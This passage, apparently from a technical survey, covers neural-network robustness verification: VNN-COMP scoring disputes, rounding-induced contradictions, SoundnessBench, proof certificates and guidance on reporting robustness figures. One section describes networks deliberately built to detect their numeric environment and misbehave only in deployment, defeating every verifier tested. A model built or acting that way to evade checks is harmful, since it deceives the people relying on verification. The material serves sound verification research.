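For the first step, the earlier checklist covers most mismatches, but the file that states the property can cause others. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, uses a format called VNN-LIB. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax or standard parser, so every team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. A VNN-LIB file also describes a counterexample rather than robustness, so "unsatisfiable" means that the network is robust. Two tools can also disagree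 about the same input, without either having made a calculation error, if one counts equal scores for two classes as a failure and the other doesn't.

In the second step, the replay should use the exact stored numbers. Suppose a pixel may not exceed 110/255 (0.43137255 to eight decimals), and someone saves the counterexample with that pixel rounded to 0.431373. The saved value is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ too high, which puts the input outside the certified region. Moving the pixel back to its limit and running the network again shows whether the counterexample depended on the excess.

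The third step helps to separate rounding errors from larger faults. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, rounds each result with a relative error of up to 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A sum of 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100 can therefore be wrong by as much as 0.006, though the errors usually cancel to much less. On a network with sums of this size, a margin of −2 probably isn't a rounding effect, but a margin of −0.000001 may be. Running the same input on different hardware and with different batch sizes shows roughly how much the margin can vary.

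For the fourth step, stored single-precision weights convert to double precision without any change. Interval arithmetic gives a stronger result. It replaces each number with a range and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the final range is certain to contain the exact margin. This takes little time for a single input. The two calculations together settle most cases:

| Network as deployed | Network in exact arithmetic | Conclusion |
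|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The certificate is false |
| Wrong | Right | The certificate may be true of the exact network, but it doesn't hold for the deployed one |
| Right | Wrong | The certificate is false for the exact network, although the deployed network handles this input correctly |
| Right | Right | The input is not a counterexample |

If the certificate is false, the counterexample can help locate the bug. A verifier based on relaxations computes a range for every unit, and each unit's actual value on the counterexample should fall within that range. The first value outside its range shows which layer's bound is wrong. ACT, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, automatically checks its own bounds against sampled runs of the network in this way. If the verifier split the problem into cases, the comparison has to use a case that contains the counterexample. If no case contains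 it, the split left out part of the region.

### When both claims are right

A proof and a counterexample can both be correct if the proof concerns real numbers and the deployed network rounds. Take a network with one unit per layer and the margin

$$g(x) = \big((2^{24} + x) - 2^{24}\big) - 0.25$$

The first layer adds 2²⁴, the second subtracts it, and the third subtracts 0.25. ReLUs after the first two layers have no effect, because their inputs are never negative for the values of x used below. In exact arithmetic, the margin is x − 0.25. For an original input of 1.25, the margin reaches zero at x = 0.25, so r* is 1. A proof of robustness up to 0.5 is therefore correct.

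Single-precision numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart. At x = 1, the first layer's exact result lies halfway between two of them, and the computer rounds it down to 2²⁴. The second layer then gives 0 and the third gives −0.25, so a change of 0.25 produces a wrong answer. At the original input, the first layer rounds up and the margin is 1.75, so the network's answer is correct. The certified bound of 0.5 exceeds the attack's 0.25, but both claims are true because r* is 1 for the exact network and 0.25 for the single-precision one.

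Repeating the calculation in double precision gives a margin of 0.75 at x = 1, because that format can represent 2²⁴ + 1. Changing the order of operations can have the same effect. Single-precision software also gives 0.75 if it combines the first two layers and cancels the large numbers before adding x.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use sums like these to prove that theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if it correctly bounds what the deployed network computes. Parallel hardware may add the same terms in a different order from one run to the next, so one input can have several possible outputs, and a practically sound verifier has to cover all of them. Running the verifier itself in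 exact arithmetic doesn't help, because its bounds still describe the exact network.

Szász and colleagues also built networks that detect the environment they run in. A unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision, so it can act as a switch that makes a network behave normally in one environment and give the wrong class in another. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of these networks in deployment. They conclude that none of those verifiers is practically sound, and say they know of no current verifier that is.

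Two earlier attacks relied on narrower weaknesses. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical errors in the verifier's mixed-integer programming solver. Szász and colleagues note that verifiers based on sound bound propagation don't have this weakness. Jia and Rinard (2021) exploited rounding in the network, but their attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. The newer networks can also exploit a difference in the order of operations.

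These results show what a malicious designer could do, but not how often ordinary trained networks have the problem. A network that switches to wrong answers on most inputs would also fail an ordinary accuracy test, provided someone runs it in the environment where the network will be used.

### How VNN-COMP settles disagreements

VNN-COMP has to settle many contradictions between proofs and counterexamples. In 2026, the regular track had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit, and thirteen tools took part. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and scores zero for "unknown".

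The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that claims a violation. It has to supply an input, and the organisers run the network on that input and ignore any outputs the tool reported. If the counterexample is valid, the tools that claimed a proof are wrong. If it is invalid or missing, the tool that claimed the violation is wrong.

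This is a sensible way to settle a disagreement, but a false proof still earns 10 points if no tool finds a counterexample. The scoring also rewards confident guesses, because an answer has a positive expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 150/160, or about 94 per cent.

On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the verifier ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while the next-best tool proved 123. ACT received the top score and no penalty. But the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose unsound verifiers. The absence of penalties is therefore almost no evidence of whether the 77 additional proofs come from a real advance or a bug.

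### Why tolerances caused contradictions

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the conditions to within a small tolerance, because different machines round differently. As a result, two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if a network's margin is 1 − x and the original input is 0, then r* is 1, and a proof of robustness up to 0.99995 is correct. But a checker that allows inputs to exceed that limit by 0.0001 also accepts x = 1.00005 as a counterexample. The network does fail at that input, but the input lies outside the radius in the original question.

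In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) scored the same answers with no tolerance and with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. On the regular track, the tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 62 to 495. Each tool's counts of accepted proofs and counterexamples show that all 433 additional errors were claims of robustness.

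SobolBox, a tool that looks for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, made 382 of those 433 claims. Its search can miss the true extremes, and its developer describes its claims of robustness as unsound. The other 51 claims came from NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and may well have been right about the exact networks, since the counterexamples against them were valid only with the tolerance.

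Each tool had the same number of accepted counterexamples in both scorings. The scoring without tolerance therefore seems to have credited both the borderline counterexamples and the robustness claims they contradicted. The tolerance seems to have affected only whether a borderline counterexample could refute a robustness claim.

Under the 2026 rules, the altered input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can refute a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its 10 points, but the organisers can't use the input to penalise other tools.

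In the example, x = 1.00005 is now invalid because it lies outside the region. At x = 0.99995 the margin is 0.00005, so that input would earn points without refuting the proof. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn 10 points, so the scores alone don't show which is true. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds. Fixing its version makes the verdict reproducible, but a different program could give another verdict on an input very close to the boundary.

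### What the 2026 errors show

The 2026 report counts 1,135 incorrect results on the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Sentence classification (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Sentence classification (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shift (7), aircraft collision avoidance (3) |
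| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The total is a poor measure of false proofs, because it also includes invalid and missing counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples made them invalid. The organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples, so this bug probably explains most of its 955 errors. The other twelve tools made 180 detected errors, less than 1 per cent of their answers.

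The report doesn't give causes for most of those 180, but its counts sometimes narrow them down. On the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the tools together decided all 186 instances and found counterexamples for 47. ACT found valid counterexamples for 46 of the 47. That leaves only one instance where it could have given a false proof, so at least two of its three errors on this benchmark must be invalid counterexamples.

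NeuralSAT's errors on sentence classification are harder to interpret. At least 58 of the 86 errors were on instances that do have counterexamples, where NeuralSAT may have claimed a false proof or supplied the wrong input. In either case, it scored zero on the benchmark, and would have scored 89 out of 100 if it had answered "unknown" on those 86 instances.

Having few penalties is weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox received credit for 204 claims of robustness and had only two incorrect results, even though its method cannot prove robustness. Five tools had no incorrect results, including NNV, which uses a method with only probabilistic guarantees for some large networks, and Vibecheck, which was developed in two months with an AI coding assistant. Their record shows that no other tool's results exposed an error in theirs on these instances.

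### Benchmarks with planted counterexamples

A better test of soundness uses instances on which a false proof is easy to recognise. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, which contains synthetic problems, some with counterexamples that the designers planted and made hard for standard attacks such as PGD to find. If a verifier claims a proof on one of these, the planted input refutes it, even if every attack has failed. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks:

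| Tool | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |

NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN were the only tools with incorrect results. The published counts don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so they don't establish that either verifier is unsound. α,β-CROWN decided 59 instances correctly, and NeuralSAT decided 27.

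SuperSimple is a useful comparison because it searches for counterexamples only with PGD. It found none, although at least 45 of the 60 instances have one. An evaluator who relied on PGD would have had no evidence against a false proof on any of those instances.

The SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 small networks, each encoding a generated logical formula, and half of the formulas have a solution. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the right answer is known without any verifier. Each input stands for a logical variable and must be 0 or 1. The network's second output enforces this because it is positive for all other inputs, and a valid counterexample needs it to be zero or less.

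A small rounding error can invalidate these counterexamples. The second output is continuous and takes positive values arbitrarily close to every valid counterexample, so it must be exactly zero at the counterexample itself. If an input is 0.99999 instead of 1, the counterexample is invalid, though it may still be accepted under the tolerance. SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results on this benchmark and CORA had one, but the report doesn't state whether rounding caused them.

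Both benchmarks can reveal errors but can't establish soundness. The networks in SoundnessBench use only a few common operations, so a verifier could pass and still handle other operations incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions use known answers as the ground truth for scoring, which the organisers hadn't yet started to do.

### Checking the proof itself

The burden of proof could be more balanced if verifiers had to supply evidence for robustness as well. A proof-producing verifier writes out a certificate that a separate, much simpler program can check. The network from the previous section with margin 1 − relu(x) + relu(−x) gives a small example. Suppose a verifier claims that it is robust for changes of up to 0.9 from an original input of 0. The certificate splits the claim into two cases:

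- If x ≥ 0, the margin is 1 − x, so a failure needs x ≥ 1. But the permitted region requires x ≤ 0.9.
- If x ≤ 0, the margin is again 1 − x, so a failure needs x ≥ 1. But this case requires x ≤ 0.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every permitted input and that each one ends in a contradiction. For a larger network, the certificate gives multipliers for each case. The checker multiplies the linear constraints by these numbers and adds them up to get an impossible statement, such as 1 ≤ 0. It can do this with exact fractions, so an error in the verifier's search or in its solver's rounding can't make a false proof pass.

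Certificates may be too large to store or check when a network has many unstable ReLUs. Checking one also assumes that the network and the property were translated into constraints correctly. Both competition reports describe mandatory proofs of robustness as a long-term goal, so the organisers still accept robustness claims without proofs.

Another approach is to prove once that a verifier's rules are sound for every network. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) developed ProveSound to do this in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*. Researchers usually write such proofs by hand, which takes expertise and time. With ProveSound, they describe the verifier's rules in a small specialised language, and an automated solver tries to prove that each rule's output range contains every value the network could produce from the input range.

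Such a check can catch a sign error in the rule for ReLUs, for example. The correct upper line for an unstable unit is u(y − l)/(u − l). If someone writes y + l instead of y − l, then with l = −1 and u = 1 the line gives 0 at y = 1, where the ReLU outputs 1. The relaxation then excludes a value the unit can take, so a proof based on it may be false. ProveSound either finds an error of this kind or proves the rule sound for networks with any number of layers.

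ProveSound checks the mathematical rules, not the program that carries them out, so a rule it proves correct can still have a faulty implementation. Singh and colleagues separate the two because verifier libraries are large and use programming techniques that are hard to analyse. A proof of the bounding rules would not have found Agate's bug, which was in the code that prepared counterexamples.

Checking a certificate or proving the rules does not remove the difference between exact and deployed networks. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible solution, because its rounding errors have known limits, but the deployed network then has to use it too. A verifier could also require the margin to exceed the largest rounding error the deployed software could make. That allowance has to depend on the size of the network's intermediate values. In the example with 2²⁴, rounding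 changed the margin by 1, so a fixed allowance of 10⁻⁴ would have been too small.

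## Reporting robustness figures so that others can judge them

The organisers of VNN-COMP can settle contradictory results because they have the network file, the property and the altered input. Readers of a paper have only what it reports. If it gives just one percentage and the name of an attack, they can't tell how far off the percentage may be or compare it with anyone else's, however careful the experiments were.

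### What a report needs to contain

A report has to say whether each figure is a proved bound, an attack result, an exact value or an estimate, because that determines which way the figure can err. It also has to name the quantity that each bound limits, because "lower bound" alone doesn't tell readers whether the figure came from a proof or an attack. Melis and colleagues, for example, describe training in terms of the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause. An attack gives a lower bound on that loss and a proof gives an upper bound, whereas for robust accuracy the proof gives the lower bound and the attack gives the upper bound.

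Readers need both ends of the interval to see how much remains unknown. The undecided share is a useful check because it should equal accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy. If it doesn't, the two accuracy figures probably cover different inputs or use different denominators.

Readers can reject impossible claims if the norm, radius and input range are reported. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if pixels run from 0 to 1, an l-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey. No classifier can then do better than random guessing. A claim of 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at "radius 0.5" is therefore impossible in l-infinity but plausible in l2.

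Preprocessing can also affect results, even when it looks harmless. In the documentation for the RobustBench leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that in 2022 they found that one of its ImageNet tests, which measures accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as fog, had been resizing and cropping images unnecessarily. Correcting this changed the order of the top two models.

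The number of inputs can matter more than the strength of the attack. The same documentation includes a tutorial that tests a CIFAR-10 model with a leaderboard score of 59.53 per cent. The tutorial runs two of AutoAttack's four attacks on 50 images, and the model still classifies 52 per cent of them correctly. This weaker test gives the lower figure because, with only 50 images, chance alone can move the result by about 14 points.

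Attack settings can change a robustness figure several-fold. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a published defence that claimed 52.4 per cent robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50 per cent, and running its gradient-free component from 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.40 per cent. A report therefore needs to give each attack's type and its number of steps and restarts, and describe any changes made to adapt it to the defence. Carlini and colleagues also ask evaluators to explain how they chose the settings, and prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones.

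For a proof, the report should give the verifier's version, time limit, hardware and numerical precision. Hardware matters because a one-minute limit allows different amounts of work on different machines. In VNN-COMP, Ladner and colleagues let each team choose a machine with 8, 32 or 64 virtual processors, and some of the machines had a graphics card. The developers of α,β-CROWN publish their competition version separately from the main one so that others can reproduce its results.

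If a guarantee comes from sampling, its confidence level shows how often it may fail, and the confidence level and sample count together show how large a value it could have returned. For randomized smoothing, readers also need the noise level, since it determines which classifier the certificate covers.

Per-input results let other people improve the interval without repeating the work. If someone later breaks 20 more inputs, they need the list to tell how many of those were undecided and whether any had been proven robust. Saved counterexamples are also easy to check and take little space. In 32-bit precision, 340 altered CIFAR-10 images take about 4 megabytes.

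### A model table

This table describes Model A, the running example, after a complete verifier checked 50 of its 110 undecided inputs. The counts follow from that example, and the other details are fictional.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | Model A, 32-bit weights, preprocessing included in the published file |
| Inputs | 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, with a published list; all percentages are shares of these 1,000 |
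| Allowed changes | l-infinity, at most 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1; pixels stay in that range; any wrong class counts |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 85.0% (850) |
| Certified accuracy (proved lower bound) | 45.0% (450) |
| Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | 51.0% (510) |
| Undecided | 6.0% (60) |
| Estimated robust accuracy | 49.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.3% to 50.9%, from the random sample of 50 |
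| Range for new images | About 42% to 54%, after adding sampling error at 95% confidence |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, standard version; PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts; no adaptation, since the network has no added defence |
| First verifier | Relaxation, version 2.1, on the 520 inputs that survived the attacks; limit of 60 seconds each |
| Second verifier | Complete, version 1.4, on 50 random undecided inputs; limit of one hour each, no time-outs |
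| Hardware and precision | One graphics card; verifiers use 64-bit numbers and make no allowance for rounding in the network |
| Files | Result for each input, 340 altered images, code |

An abstract has room for only the main result: "On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Model A's robust accuracy for l-infinity changes of up to 2/255 is between 45.0 per cent (proved) and 51.0 per cent (unbroken by AutoAttack, PGD and a complete verifier)."

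### The same data in a poor report

A careless report could summarise those results like this: "Model A is 60 per cent robust at ε = 2. Formal verification confirmed robustness for 80 per cent of the inputs tested." Both percentages are arithmetically correct. The first is the 510 unbroken inputs divided by the 850 that the model classified correctly, and the second is the 40 proofs divided by the 50 inputs given to the complete verifier.

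A reader would probably conclude that 600 of the 1,000 images are safe, although the attacks failed on only 510 and only 450 are proven safe. Model A would also appear as robust as Model B from the earlier comparison, although B withstood attack on 60 per cent of all inputs and A on only 51 per cent.

The second sentence is worse because it suggests that a verifier proved 80 per cent of all inputs robust, which would contradict the 60 per cent under attack. The 80 per cent applies only to inputs that the first verifier had left undecided, but a reader who misses this might spend days looking for a bug in the verifier.

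The radius is also ambiguous. On these images, an l-infinity change of 2/255 has an l2 norm of at most 0.43. A reader who takes ε = 2 to be an l2 distance will think the model withstands changes more than four times as large as any in the test.

### Wording

| Avoid | Write instead |
|---|---|
| "The robustness is 51%." | "The attacks left 51% of the inputs unbroken." |
| "CLEVER gives a lower bound of 0.07." | "CLEVER estimates a lower bound at 0.07; r* may be smaller." |
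| "45% are certified, so 55% are vulnerable." | "45% have a proof, 49% are misclassified or broken, and 6% are undecided." |
| "The defence is robust to AutoAttack, so it is secure." | "AutoAttack found no adversarial example for these inputs." |
| "The input failed verification." | "The verifier reached its time limit" or "The verifier found a counterexample." |
| "The estimate lies between the bounds, which confirms it." | "The bounds do not rule out the estimate." |
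| "The network is 99.9% certified." | "Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being invalid." |

Established terms can mislead too. RobustBench's "best known robust accuracy" column gives the lowest accuracy found under any attack so far, which is only the best known upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

If a later attack reduces a defence's accuracy from 99 to 80 per cent, Carlini and colleagues advise quoting the 80 because "the original result is wrong". The 99 is still correct if the original paper presented it as an upper bound, but any comparison should use the 80.

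### What existing guidance requires

Carlini and colleagues' checklist sorts common mistakes into three groups. The most serious group covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes, attacks adapted to the defence, accuracy on unaltered inputs, attack settings, and the release of code and models. Proofs appear only in the last group, for special cases, because in 2019 proof methods mostly worked on networks designed for them. The checklist doesn't include the share of inputs left undecided, the verifier's settings or saved counterexamples.

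*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* presents its checklist as a living document, but the paper dates from February 2019, before AutoAttack. It also warns that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. An ineffective defence could satisfy them all, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

RobustBench standardises attack evaluations more strictly. Croce and colleagues require a public paper and a copy of the model, which its developers may share privately. They mark results as unverified until they have the model. The network must have gradients that aren't generally zero, give the same output every time for the same input, and classify without running an optimisation. AutoAttack raises a warning if its gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because this may indicate gradient masking.

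These rules make entries comparable, but the leaderboard gives no lower bounds. Croce and colleagues left them out because certified bounds often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification. That is a reasonable basis for ranking by attack results, but without the bounds, readers can't see how large the gap is between them and the attack results. The rule against randomness also excludes randomized smoothing, although Croce and colleagues acknowledge its provable guarantees in their documentation.

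The standard record for an entry has fields for the radius, the accuracy on unaltered images, the accuracy under AutoAttack and the figure that the original paper reported. One model's record lists a reported accuracy of 58 per cent and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 53.42 per cent. Listing both is good practice that other reports could copy. The record has no fields for individual inputs or altered images.

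The ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural-network robustness is divided by method. Part 1 (2021) is a technical report with background on existing methods, and Part 2 (2023) is a standard on formal methods, which prove properties. Part 3 covers statistical methods and is still a draft, and its cover warns that it may not be referred to as an International Standard (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO lists the draft's voting period as closed, and ISS, Serbia's standards body, dates that stage to 28 April 2026. StandICT.eu, which tracks standards, still listed Part 3 as a draft in September.

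The scopes of ISO/IEC 24029 Part 2 and the draft Part 3 cover how to select, apply and manage formal and statistical methods, respectively. Neither scope mentions reporting a proof together with an attack result. A report that claims only to "follow ISO/IEC 24029" could be giving either a proof under Part 2 or a statistical estimate under the draft Part 3.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article treats robustness mainly as resilience to errors and faults, and mentions adversarial examples under cybersecurity. It sets no norm, radius or minimum score, so a declaration of "robustness" under the Act may be unrelated to r*.

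European standards are meant to supply the detail. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* explains that the European Commission requested standards for robustness and accuracy, and that companies that follow them would be presumed to conform to the Act. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible for the standards, announced an "exceptional and temporary" measure to speed up the work.

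Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, listed a quality-management standard as published in September 2026, but no published European standard on robustness. The first part of the AI trustworthiness framework was still under development. Accuracy now has its own draft, which StandICT.eu lists as prEN 18229-4, but DIN, the German standards body, opened a project for it only in August. CEN and CENELEC sent out a separate draft on cybersecurity for comment in May 2026, which may matter more for adversarial examples because of how Article 15 divides the subject.

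### Do published papers follow the guidance?

There seems to be no systematic survey of how many papers report the items in any of these lists. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who repeated other people's evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues could obtain the source code, either publicly or on request, for all thirteen defences they broke in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Good disclosure therefore helps others find mistakes in an evaluation, though it doesn't make the evaluation correct.

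The researchers selected the thirteen defences themselves, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common good reporting is. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They also mention a project whose researchers spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing them. Releasing code and models would avoid much of that work.

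### When full reporting costs too much

The objection that evaluation takes too much computation is strongest for certificates. Li used only 200 noise samples per input for the intrusion-detection certificates because every sample requires running a language model. The usual 100,000 samples would have taken 500 times as many runs. Li states the sample count, the failure probability and the norm of the certificate, so readers can work out how much the small sample limits the result.

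Most other items take almost no effort to report, because anyone who ran the experiment already knows the norm, the denominator, the software versions and the number of steps. A tight budget is a good reason for reporting a wide interval, but not for leaving out one end. If no verifier can handle the network, the proved lower bound is zero, and every input that survived the attacks is undecided. For Model A, the interval would then have been 0 to 52.0 per cent.

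A verifier that is too slow for the whole test set can still run on a random sample of it. If it proves 45 of 100 sampled inputs robust, at least about 36 per cent of the test set is robust, at 95 per cent confidence. This is far more informative than a lower bound of zero and takes a tenth of the computing time of verifying 1,000 inputs.

For a large model, a minimum report would contain:

1. The norm, radius, input range and definition of a wrong answer.
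2. The number of inputs, how the evaluators chose them, and the accuracy without changes.
3. Accuracy under attack, labelled as an upper bound, with each attack's type, steps, restarts and any adaptation to the defence.
4. Certified accuracy on all inputs or a random subset, with the verifier's version, time limit and precision, or the words "no lower bound available".
5. The sample count and confidence level for every result that depends on sampling.
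6. A file with the outcome for each input and every successful altered input.

A company that can't publish its model can give an independent evaluator access to it. The evaluator can then confirm the upper bound by running the model once on each unaltered test input and each saved counterexample, which takes far less computation than repeating the attacks.
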